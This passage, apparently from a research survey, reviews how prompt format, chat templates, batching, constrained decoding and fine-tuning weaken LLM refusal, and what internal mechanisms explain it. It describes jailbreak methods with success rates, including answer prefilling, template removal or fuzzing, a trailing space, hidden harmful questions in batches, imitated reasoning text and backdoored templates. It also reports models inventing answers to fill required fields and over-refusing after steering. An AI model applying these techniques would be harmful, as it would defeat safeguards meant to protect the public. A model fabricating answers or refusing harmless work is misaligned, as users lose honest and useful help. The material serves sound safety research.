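In all these experiments, the model could ignore the form and write a refusal. Some software prevents this through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the schema. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer this as a way to get reliable data from their models, according to *ExtractBench* (2026). *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) and *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) describe how such constraints can weaken refusal, and the 2025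 paper adds that safeguards on the prompt did not check the schema. A high jailbreak success rate under these conditions is partly due to the software, because the model may be unable to write an ordinary refusal.

Many models can also respond by taking an action, such as calling a search tool. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how this affects refusal in six open-weight models. Presenting the task as work for an agent changed refusal rates by −2 to +8 percentage points. Models refused less often when they had tools available, and even less often when the prompt asked them to use one.

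### Invented answers to harmless questions

If models tend to complete whatever form they get, they should also do so when the request is harmless. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this with questions that have no answer. In the main experiment, 13 models saw a social media post with its like and reply counts but not the replies themselves, and had to describe how people had reacted. An honest response would say that there is no evidence.

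Each model answered in prose, in a form that let it mark any field as unknown, and in a form where it had to fill every field. The table gives the percentage of responses that invented a reaction:

| Model | Prose | Form with an "unknown" option | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
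| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The clearest evidence comes from GPT-5.5, which almost never invented a reaction in prose but always did when the form required one. The open-weight models' 100% rate is less striking because they usually invented reactions in prose too.

Some models resist the pressure to complete a form. Haiku refused to fill in the required form all 40 times, and Opus refused 39 out of 53 times. Sonnet, from the same developer, usually filled it in. Usman concludes that resistance depends on training, not size.

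A second experiment suggests that GPT-5.5 invents answers when it has nowhere to say that it doesn't know. The model received 20 customer-support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. It had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, and it invented one every time. The form also required a quotation from the customer in a free text field, where the model always wrote that none was available.

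As with the refusal option in multiple-choice questions, some models behaved much better once the form had a place for the right answer, but Llama-3.1-8B did not. It invented reactions in every form that offered an "unknown" option. It and four other open-weight models did the same under constrained decoding, and none of the five ever chose "unknown" in the fields that mattered.

Usman did not test harmful requests, so the connection with refusal is an inference. But a general tendency to complete forms would help explain why a form can weaken refusal even when the harmful request is stated openly.

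### One question among several

Some developers use batch prompting, which means putting several questions into one prompt to avoid paying to repeat the same instructions each time. Kim and colleagues placed one undisguised harmful question among unrelated harmless ones and tested six models: GPT-5.3-Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. On average, the models gave a harmful answer to the harmful question 62.2% of the time on JailbreakBench and 66.6% on StrongREJECT, compared with less than 1% on both for plain questions. A majority vote of three guard classifiers determined whether an answer was harmful.

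The batch prompts also contained instructions about the answers, including instructions not to refuse or give warnings. To find out whether these explained the result, the team gave four of the models the same instructions with only the harmful question. These are the success rates on JailbreakBench:

| Model | Plain question | One question with instructions | Batch with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
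| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 3% | 55% |
| Phi-4 | 0% | 1% | 65% |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 0% | 1% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 66% |

The instructions have almost no effect without the batch, so the batch is necessary for the high rates. But the comparison doesn't include a batch without the instructions. The batch may also have little effect alone, as was true of both the scenario and the closing instructions in the role-play experiment. The increase of 51 to 65 points is the effect of adding a batch to a prompt that already tells the model not to refuse.

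Other controls rule out some simpler explanations. A batch is longer than a single question, but making it more than four times as long with irrelevant text only lowered the attack's success rate on Qwen3-8B from 82% to 79%. The effect also doesn't depend on one kind of harmless question, since the success rate across four sources of questions ranged from 42% to 57% on Llama and from 72% to 82% on Qwen. Replacing the batch of unanswered questions with 128 worked examples of questions and answers gave a success rate of 0% on Llama, whether the examples were harmful or harmless.

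The position and number of harmful questions in the batch both matter. Llama's rate varied between 5% and 48% depending on where the harmful question came in a list of seven, and the main results use positions that worked relatively well. When the number of harmful questions rose from one to two in a batch of the same size, GPT-5.3-Chat's rate fell from 52% to 9%, and with three it fell to zero. Llama's fell more slowly, from 55% to 45% and then 32%. The models seem to answer partly because most of the questions in the batch are harmless.

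Adding harmless material to a request can also increase refusals. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank image to harmless requests that might sound harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on these requests rose from 12% to 63%, but stayed at 2% for neutral requests. GPT-4o mini also refused far more of the harmful-sounding requests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. The blank image reduced the success rate of harmful requests by 5 to 18 points, so a test with only harmful requests would have made the image look like a safety improvement.

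## Does the model's own chat template affect refusal?

In the experiments so far, the format was part of the user's message. Changing the chat template around that message can also weaken refusal, even if the user's words stay the same.

### From a conversation to a stream of tokens

The chat template turns a conversation into a single sequence of tokens. Suppose a user asks how to bake bread. The template adds a marker for the start of a turn and the label "user" before the question, and a marker for the end of the turn after it. Then it adds another start marker and the label "assistant". The model continues from that point, and the continuation is its answer. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ChatBug*, write the sequence as

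x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

where m is the user's message, b and e are the start and end markers, r₁ and r₂ are the two labels, and ⊕ joins the pieces together.

Developers usually safety-tune models on conversations in the chat template. The model therefore learns to refuse harmful requests surrounded by the template's markers. Its earlier training taught it to continue text of any kind, so without the markers, a harmful question may look more like the beginning of a web page than a request to an assistant. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* that the labels and turn boundaries are closely tied to what a model has learned about refusing.

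### Removing or replacing the template

The ChatBug study, first released in 2024, sent the 520 AdvBench requests to models with their normal template, with no template, and with a template from another model. The table gives the share of responses that a guard classifier judged harmful:

| Model | Own template | No template | ChatML (OpenAI's template) | Vicuna's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
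| Vicuna-7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% | – |
| Mistral-7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% | 4.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | – | 77.7% |

All five models gave more harmful answers without a template. With a different template, Llama-3 still gave almost no harmful answers, and Mistral gave fewer than with its own. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training under one template carries over to others, but Vicuna and GPT-3.5 gave about as many harmful answers with a different template as with none.

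The measured rate depends a good deal on the judge. Vicuna's rate with no template was 90.6%, rather than 40.4%, under a simpler count of responses without a refusal phrase. About half of its responses were apparently neither refusals nor harmful answers.

The same study also left the template intact but supplied the first few words of the assistant's answer, which the model then continued. With one fixed opening, Llama-3's jailbreak success rate rose from 0% to 84.2%. Supplying the first words also raised the rate on hosted models whose templates the team couldn't change, from 2.1% to 83.5% on Gemini Pro and from 0% to 24.2% on Claude 3 Opus.

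After further training on altered templates, with 20 passes through the data, Vicuna gave no harmful answers when its template was missing or replaced, but its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 6.28 to 6.02. After five passes, the rate of harmful answers was down to 2.6% with no template but still 33.3% with ChatML, so learning to refuse without a template evidently did little for refusal under a different one.

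*TEMPLATEFUZZ* repeated the template changes on newer models. Llama-3-8B behaved much as before, with a success rate of 67% without a template and less than 6% with either replacement. Qwen3-8B showed the opposite pattern. Its success rate was less than 3% with its own template, 12.5% without a template, and 57% and 38% with the two replacements. One of the replacements was ChatML, whose turn markers Qwen models already use, so unfamiliar markers can't be the whole explanation.

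Removing the template also made some models worse at ordinary tasks. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on 1,140 multiple-choice questions fell by about 30%, and the model sometimes repeated itself endlessly. Some of the drop in refusals may therefore come from a more general breakdown.

Budathoki and colleagues removed parts of the template separately, on three small models and the HarmBench requests. These are the attack success rates:

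| Model | Full template | No sequence or turn-end markers | No role labels | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 17.7% | 32.4% | 48.8% | 32.1% |

Removing any or all of the chat template raised the jailbreak success rate. For Gemma and Qwen, removing only the role labels raised it more than removing the whole template. No single part accounts for the effect in all three models.

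### One extra character

Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) found in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* that adding one space to the end of the chat template could stop some models from refusing. They tested eight open-weight models of 6 to 8 billion parameters on 100 AdvBench requests and counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success. A hand check of 80 responses agreed with this count in 74 cases. The extra space raised the success rate from 3% to 100% for Vicuna-7B and from 21% to 58% for Mistral-7B, but only from 0% to 3% for Llama-3-8B, and the rate stayed at 0% for Llama-2-7B.

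Lin and colleagues think the effect comes from how software divides text into tokens. Most systems merge a space with the word that usually follows it, so a space on its own is rare in training text, and what follows it is most often a number. None of the models began an answer with a number under the normal template, but many did after the extra space. They think the space prompts the model to start a numbered list, and that once it has started one, it no longer refuses.

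Researchers tested whether the effect of an extra space depends on what a model has learned to expect after a space. They trained two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 examples, putting a space in front of each example for only one copy. Adding a space to the template then got past refusal 23% of the time in the copy trained with spaces and 99% of the time in the other, which supports the idea. But the copy trained with spaces was still vulnerable to other punctuation marks, so the training helped with spaces without fixing the general weakness.

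The models in this study are now old, and those with the most careful safety tuning showed little change. The finding still matters to anyone who writes the software around a model, because they could easily add a stray space without noticing.

### When the template increases harmful answers

The results so far suggest that a model is safest with its own template, but there is at least one apparent exception. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, used 210 harmful questions, both in complete form and with unfinished endings that lead into an answer. They compared two models with and without their chat templates:

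| Model | Template | Complete question | Unfinished question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 32.9% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes | 16.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 24.3% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 42.4% | 65.5% |

The Llama result makes sense because, without a template, a model most naturally continues an unfinished sentence. In the study's other tests, refusals tended to come only after the sentence had ended. A template ends the user's turn and begins the assistant's, which gives the model a natural place to refuse.

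For Qwen3-4B, however, the template roughly doubled the success rate of unfinished questions and raised the rate for complete ones. The study doesn't explain why. One possibility is that the template makes the model better at answering questions in general, including harmful ones. But in the experiment by Budathoki and colleagues, another Qwen model, Qwen-2.5-3B, gave more harmful answers without its template.

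The size of these figures depends on a very low threshold for success. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 1, and Kim and colleagues counted any score above 0 as a jailbreak, even though the scoring instructions describe responses up to 0.2 as having no harmful content. Across the study's main experiments, raising the cut-off to 0.5 reduces the average jailbreak rate from 26.4% to 13.8% for complete questions and from 38.4% to 25.0% for unfinished ones, so the gap between the two remains. The study reports no such check for the comparison with and without a template, so it isn't clear whether the Qwen3 result would hold at a higher cut-off.

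### Searching for a weak template

The tests above change a template in a few fixed ways. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* describes an automated search that makes many small changes to a model's default template and keeps those that get more harmful answers with little loss of accuracy. The search covered 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Under the default template, 11 of them answered less than 3% of the AdvBench requests. After 100 rounds of search per model, the best template for each had an average success rate of 90.5%. The average rises to 98.2% if a request counts as answered when any of the best five templates works, with an average accuracy loss of 1.1%.

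These results come from the worst templates the search could find, so they are weak evidence of what an accidental change would do. But they show that refusal can fail in a model that otherwise works normally, which removing the whole template could not show.

Some of the changes also affect more than formatting. A new system message gives the model different instructions, and a new ending to the template can supply the start of an answer. The more relevant test of format changed only the delimiters (the markers and line breaks that separate parts of the conversation). On Llama-2-7B, the best template of this kind had a jailbreak success rate of 55%, compared with 0% for the default template and 96% when the search could change everything.

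The success rates come from a program that looks for typical phrases. On 520 hand-labeled responses, it was right 88% of the time and wrongly counted about 8% of refusals as jailbreaks. That error is too small to explain success rates above 90%.

### Who can change a template

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can change its template. In many cases the template is a small program stored in the same file as the model's parameters, and it runs every time the model receives a message. That file often doesn't come from the company that trained the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) describes how other people compress and repackage models to make them easier to use, and how most users assume that the template is unchanged. In April 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million files in the most common format for these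 repackaged models, and they contained 3,130 different templates. Fogel and colleagues found that the site's security scans did not detect templates with hidden malicious instructions.

A refusal rate measured on one copy of a model may therefore not hold for another copy with the same parameters but a different chat template. Researchers can also use a different template by accident if they don't know which one the model was trained with. Only four of the eight models in the single-character study came with a paper that described the training template.

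Users of a hosted service usually can't change the template, because the provider's software adds it after they send their message. Microsoft's service for GPT-3.5 was one exception, so ChatBug could test that model without its template.

Users can still imitate parts of a template inside their own message. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* tried this on five hosted models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 100 AdvBench requests. Depending on the model, 80% to 100% of the requests got a harmful answer with at least one of the five best imitations. With the single best imitation, the lowest rate on any model was 40%. The study gives no rate for plain requests to these models. Since the real template stayed in place, the experiment also tests an unusual user message, much like the formats in earlier sections.

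### The template used in fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a safety-tuned model, or train it further for a particular job. Even harmless training data can weaken refusal, and the template affects how much. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-chat on school mathematics problems and then tested it on 400 harmful requests. They counted a response as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the highest harmfulness score.

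The common practice is to fine-tune a model and then use it with the same template. When that template included a system message telling the model to be safe, the attack success rate rose from 0% before fine-tuning to 18.08% after. When the message was added only after fine-tuning, the rate was 1.08%. Accuracy on mathematics was then 30.0%, compared with 33.5% when the message was included in both stages, but still well above the 20.3% the model scored with a minimal chat template before fine-tuning.

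The same approach reduced the rate for GPT-3.5 from 27% to 4.5%, and also worked with Mistral-7B and with other training data. A likely explanation is that the model learns to comply with any request under the training template, and that this tendency is weaker under a template it didn't see in training. Lyu and colleagues say they don't yet understand the mechanism. A different safety message did not help much if the model had already seen one in training.

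Mixing examples of refusal into the training data did not remove the benefit. These examples nearly eliminated harmful answers to ordinary harmful requests, but were less effective against 100 requests disguised as mathematics problems. Of these, 12% still succeeded when the safety message was present in both training and use, compared with 4% when it was present only in use.

In September 2026, Budathoki and colleagues found a similar effect with distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. They trained three small models on harmless instructions, either with the chat template or without its special markers, and then tested them all with the template. On SORRY-Bench, another list of harmful requests, the success rate against Gemma-2-2B rose from 16.0% to 51.4% after training with the template, but only to 19.2% after training without it. On HarmBench, the rate against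 Qwen-2.5-3B rose from 17.7% to 30.8% with the template and stayed at 17.8% without it. The models trained without the template also improved less at following instructions.

Fine-tuning a model without its chat template may partly shift the loss of refusal to prompts that also lack the template. When the team also ran SORRY-Bench without the template, models fine-tuned this way had jailbreak success rates 13 to 21 points higher than the original models in the same format. With the template, their rates changed by −1 to +3 points. The HarmBench results are less consistent, and Llama's go in the opposite direction. Still, a developer who tests a fine-tuned model only with its normal template could miss much of the loss.

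## Why would a model refuse a request in one format and answer it in another?

Some explanations for the effect of format concern how developers train models, and others concern what happens inside a model as it reads a prompt and starts to answer. Most of the evidence about models' internals comes from small open-weight models, because researchers need a model's parameters to measure or change its internal state.

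### Competing objectives and gaps in safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations that researchers still use. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm. These goals usually agree, but a prompt can bring them into conflict, for example by including instructions that rule out an ordinary refusal.

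Their second explanation is mismatched generalization. A model learns to read many kinds of text in pretraining, but safety training uses fewer and less varied examples. The model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses the same framework and describes safety training as prone to overfitting, meaning a model may learn the patterns in its training examples without learning to refuse harmful requests in general.

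Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of early 2023. To create a conflict between objectives, they told GPT-4 to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase, and it then answered harmful requests. When they replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, it stopped answering them. The instruction seems to work only if a refusal would be unlikely to follow the phrase. In another test, rules against the usual wording of a refusal led to harmful answers, but the reversed rules led to none.

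A model may refuse a request in one format and answer it in another because it can read formats that its safety training didn't cover. *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* tested this explanation, called mismatched generalization, by sending GPT-4 requests in Base64, a standard text encoding that the model could read but that its safety training probably didn't cover. Encoding the request made the attack succeed more often than asking for an encoded answer did, and doing both was the most effective.

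The closing instructions in the role-play wrapper described earlier look like an example of competing objectives. Claude 2's weaker refusal of requests written in Go, compared with the same requests in Python, looks more like a gap in training.

Wei and colleagues attribute the effects of unusual answer forms and of many unrelated requests in a row to mismatched generalization, but later experiments suggest that this explanation is incomplete, because small changes within an unfamiliar format can make models refuse much more often. Most models nearly stopped giving harmful answers to multiple-choice questions when the form included an option to refuse, even though the form was about as unusual as before. GPT-5.3-Chat also gave far fewer harmful answers when a batch of questions contained two harmful ones instead of one.

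Either explanation is hard to disprove because outsiders rarely know what a developer's safety training included. Wei and colleagues did predict that making models larger would not solve the problem and could make it worse, since a more capable model understands more formats. The evidence is mixed. Smaller models refused hand-written poems slightly more often than larger ones from the same family. But the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the poetry study rarely gave unsafe responses to the machine-written poems, so capable models can learn to refuse unusual formats.

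### Refusal in the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which it calls shallow safety alignment. The study tested the safety-tuned and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge.

The safety-tuned Llama began 96.1% of its responses with one of two stock refusal phrases, and the safety-tuned Gemma began 96.7% with a single one. When the team started the base models' answers with phrases like these, Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that people who decline to explain something rarely go on to explain it. Safety training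 can therefore achieve most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely.

To check whether training had in fact worked this way, the team compared the predictions of the tuned and base models at each position in a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

The divergence between the probabilities that the tuned and base models gave to all possible next tokens was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer is under way, the tuned model predicts much the same text as the base model. When researchers supplied longer and longer openings to a harmful answer, the attack success rate against the tuned models rose from near zero to over 50%.

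Qi and colleagues attribute this to how developers train models. People who write example responses don't normally start to give harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model writes itself, so once nearly all of these begin with a refusal, training has little chance to penalize what would follow a different opening.

Shallow alignment explains why supplying the first words of an answer, or adding a space that leads a model to start a numbered list, can prevent a refusal. Sampling several responses to the same prompt may work for the same reason, since only one of them has to start with something other than a refusal.

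It may also explain why fine-tuning weakens refusal so easily. After six training steps on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens.

If refusal is shallow, it should help to train models on answers that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. Qi and colleagues found that this often made models more robust. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* reports greater robustness from combining this training with removing harmful knowledge from the model.

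Shallow alignment explains why a small change at the start of an answer can have such a large effect, but not why a prompt's format would cause that change. In most of the experiments with role-play, verse and code, the model wrote the start of the answer itself, so something in the prompt must have made a refusal less likely.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

To study what happens before a model writes the first word of its response, researchers look at its hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent each token. They treat each list as a point in space and look for directions in that space that correspond to a concept.

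A common method is to subtract the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Arditi and colleagues used this method to find a "refusal direction" in 13 open-weight chat models. Adding it to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests. Removing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones and left their general abilities intact.

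It isn't obvious that this direction represents refusal, though, because the requests that models refuse are usually also the harmful ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, therefore looked at the exceptions: harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They used Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. For the hidden state h of each exception, they calculated

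s = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂)

where μ₁ is the average state for refused harmful requests, μ₂ is the average for answered harmless ones, and cos measures how closely two directions agree. A positive score means that the exception looks more like a refused harmful request.

At the last token of the user's request, the models' internal representations of harmful requests mostly resembled each other, whether or not the models went on to answer. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer, the representations of refused requests resembled each other, whether or not the requests were harmful. The models seem to detect harm by the end of the request and determine whether to refuse while processing the template markers that follow. Removing those markers reduced Llama-3's refusal rate on AdvBench from 96.0% to 58.9% and also made the other two models refuse less.

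Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the two signals have different effects. They took harmless requests and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The models normally answered no. Moving the hidden states in the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, while moving them in the refusal direction did not. This is good evidence that the two directions differ.

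The distinction matters for jailbreaks because a model could recognize a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks work this way, reducing the refusal signal without reversing the harmfulness signal.

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), supplying the start of the answer also reduced refusals to chance level without weakening the model's harmfulness signal. A simple classifier, or probe, gave harmfulness readings of 0.91 to 0.98, as high as for refused requests. Strengthening that signal in the early part of the response partly restored refusal, but the test used 100 prompts and a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

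### What role-play changes inside the model

The role-play study by Chowdhury and colleagues also measured what happened inside the models. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state for the harmless counterparts from the average for the harmful requests, first without a wrapper and then with one. If r is the difference without a wrapper and δ is the difference with it, the score is

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

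where the dot is the usual product of two vectors. A score of 1 means that the original difference is still there at full strength, and a score of 0 means that none of it remains in the original direction.

The team calculated this at the request and at the markers where the answer begins. The table gives the ranges for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers. The models refused every request when it was sent without a wrapper.

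| Requests | At the request, refusal lost | At the start of the answer, refusal lost | At the start of the answer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 | 0.35–0.40 |

When role-play stopped a model from refusing, most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests remained at the request but not at the start of the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues call this safety-relay attenuation. Qwen3-14B showed a similar pattern on AdvBench, scoring 0.76 at the request and 0.07 at the start of the answer. But it never refused a request wrapped in role-play, so these scores can't be compared with cases where it kept refusing.

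The scores at the start of the answer were also low when the models refused. Role-play evidently weakens the signal in general, but the models sometimes refuse anyway.

Part of the contrast between the two positions arises because language models process text from left to right, so closing instructions can't change the hidden states of a request that comes before them. The persona and scenario come before the request and could have changed those states, but most of the signal remained.

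Two other objections are weaker. The mismatch in system messages can't fully explain the pattern, because Gemma showed it too and had no system message in either case. Some comparisons included only one or two cases where the model kept refusing, but the gap remained when the team excluded the smallest groups.

### Restoring the signal

To test whether the weaker signal affects refusal, Chowdhury and colleagues restored what role-play had removed by adding r − δ to the hidden states at the start of the answer, one layer at a time, without changing the prompt. At the best settings, Llama refused every AdvBench request that role-play had made it answer, for all four wrappers. Gemma refused 92% to 100% of such requests and Qwen2.5 71% to 100%, depending on the wrapper. Qwen3's refusal rate rose by at least 99 percentage points with two wrappers but only 0.2 with another.

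Conversely, weakening or reversing the signal in plain requests stopped Llama from refusing about 95% of those it had refused before.

This shows that the hidden states at the start of the answer can control refusal, but not how well the repair would work on new requests, because the team used the same requests to design and test it. They also reported the best result from many combinations of layer and strength. They applied the repair only to harmful requests, so they didn't measure over-refusal.

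A later experiment filled both gaps by using separate test requests and including harmless ones. It made a related but different change, which reversed the average effect of adding a scenario to a prompt that already had closing instructions. These are the results on AdvBench, averaged over two wrappers and two layers:

| Model | Change in harmful answers to harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests, before | Refusal of harmless requests, after |
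|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 points | 0.4% | 33.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 points | 1.2% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 points | 0.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 points | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The largest reductions in harmful answers came with the most over-refusal, and Gemma refused nearly everything. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the signal just before the answer is related more to refusal than to harm, because strengthening that signal makes a model refuse harmless requests too.

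The wrappers had already spoiled many answers to harmless requests, so refusing those requests did not always mean losing a useful answer. With the military wrapper, about 82% of Gemma's responses to harmless requests were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and only 9% were useful. After the change in one layer, Gemma refused every harmless request, but 43% of its responses still offered some useful help, such as a safer alternative.

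To locate the scenario's effect more precisely in Llama, the team also examined attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran prompts with the scenario but replaced the outputs of three heads in one layer with those from prompts without it. This reduced harmful answers by 56.2 points, and replacing the outputs of random groups of heads did not reproduce the effect.

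The researchers suspected that these heads detect whether the prompt asks the model to act out a scenario or to analyse it. But swapping the heads' outputs between different wordings of the same instruction also changed the results, so they could not confirm this. They know where some of the effect occurs for one model and one wrapper, but not what the heads respond to.

### The refusal cliff in reasoning models

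Models that reason before they answer can lose their tendency to refuse even later. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to estimate from a hidden state how likely a model was to refuse, then tracked that estimate through the model's reasoning.

In poorly aligned models, the estimate rose and levelled off at about the same height as in well-aligned ones, then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Better-aligned models, including a reasoning version of Qwen3, had little or no cliff, so the cliff seems to depend on training as well as the prompt. When the team cut the reasoning short, the cliff was smaller and the models refused more often.

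Researchers traced the sharp drop in refusal to a small set of attention heads that suppress it. Disabling 3% of these heads lowered the attack success rate below 10%, which suggests that the models had the information they needed to refuse.

What the probe measures is less certain. Its refusal examples came from AdvBench and its normal answers from ordinary conversations, so it could have learned to detect harm as much as refusal, the same ambiguity that Zhao and colleagues set out to resolve. If so, the high estimate during the reasoning may only mean that the model detects harm, and the cliff would look much like the loss of signal under role-play.

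A model can be unsafe even if its refusal rate doesn't drop sharply when the format changes. In the role-play study, Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode on answered about nine in ten requests wrapped in role-play.

### Who seems to be speaking

A different explanation is that some prompts cause a model to misidentify the source of text. The markers in a chat template label text as coming from the system, the user, the model itself or an outside tool, and these sources have different levels of authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the source more by the style of the text than by its markers.

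Researchers put each passage of web text inside the markers for five different roles, then trained a probe to identify the role from the model's hidden states. Since the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

In a conversation about gardening, the probe gave passages of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the markers were correct, 83% when there were no markers, and 85% when the markers attributed the whole conversation to the user. In a larger test with 200 conversations and four open-weight models, text written in the style of a user still scored 76% to 88% as user text when the markers attributed it to a tool.

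A model can be less likely to refuse when it confuses text in the prompt with its own reasoning. In one study, researchers added text in the style of a model's reasoning to harmful requests from StrongREJECT and tested six OpenAI models, including o4-mini and GPT-5. The jailbreak success rate averaged about 60%, compared with 0% to 4% for the requests alone. When another model rewrote the added text to keep the argument but remove the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones.

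The probe's readings also predicted whether attempts succeeded. Across 626 attempts with and without the imitated style, the success rate was 9% in the group with the lowest readings for reasoning and 90% in the group with the highest. Some of this relationship repeats the finding about style, since removing the style lowered both the reading and the success rate. But a similar pattern appeared in 1,000 attempts to hijack an AI agent with commands hidden in web pages, where success rose from 2% to 70% as the probe's readings for user text increased.

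Role confusion is the best-supported explanation for prompts that imitate another speaker. Ye and colleagues didn't test role-play or poetry, and it is unclear whether role confusion explains either. A poem doesn't usually sound like a model's reasoning or a developer's instructions. A role-play wrapper with a list of rules might resemble a system message, but that would need a separate test.

The findings about style also seem to conflict with those about chat templates. If models identified the source of a text by style alone, removing the template markers should have little effect on refusal, but it often has a large one. Both sets of results could be right if the markers are a weak guide to who is speaking but still provide the positions where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal forms.

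### Recognizing verse without refusing

Verse might avoid refusal because the model doesn't recognize it as verse. Sorokoletova and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-14B by measuring the model's attention to different parts of the prompt as it wrote the first 50 tokens of its response. They summarized the attention during each response in 72 numbers, one for each combination of three stages of writing, four groups of layers and six kinds of token, such as figurative language, harmful content and punctuation.

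A probe using these numbers could distinguish verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. It was much worse at predicting whether the response would be unsafe, with 65.8% accuracy for verse and 67.3% for prose. For verse, a rule that always predicted a safe response would have been right 53% of the time. More complex classifiers did about as well as the probe, so the probe's simplicity probably wasn't the problem.

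Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that literary jailbreaks don't work by hiding their format from the model. This is plausible, but a probe can identify verse from information the model never uses. The probe may also have relied on something other than literary style, since punctuation was among the strongest clues and the poems were much longer than the prose. Attention to each token tends to fall as a prompt gets longer.

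The verse study's poor prediction of unsafe responses doesn't show that the model lacks a signal for harm or refusal. The team looked only at attention and kept only the strongest value among the 40 heads in each layer, which could hide the effect of a few important heads. In the role-play study, just three heads in Llama had a large effect. Chowdhury and colleagues also found substantial effects in a part of the model outside the attention heads.

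### Where the explanations conflict

The research on supplied openings, role-play and reasoning models points to a similar failure, in which the model still recognizes the request as harmful but does not refuse. *HARC* (2026) suggests that some formats also weaken that recognition. A well-known persona prompt weakened the refusal signal in the prompt but left the harmfulness signal intact. CodeAttack, which puts a request inside an unfinished program, weakened both, and the model's internal state looked much like its state for harmless prompts.

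This difference roughly matches the two explanations from 2023. With a persona, the model detects the harm but something else in the prompt outweighs refusal, as competing objectives would predict. Mismatched generalization would predict the code case, where the model may not detect the harm. The match is approximate because Wei and colleagues explained refusal in terms of training and did not measure either signal.

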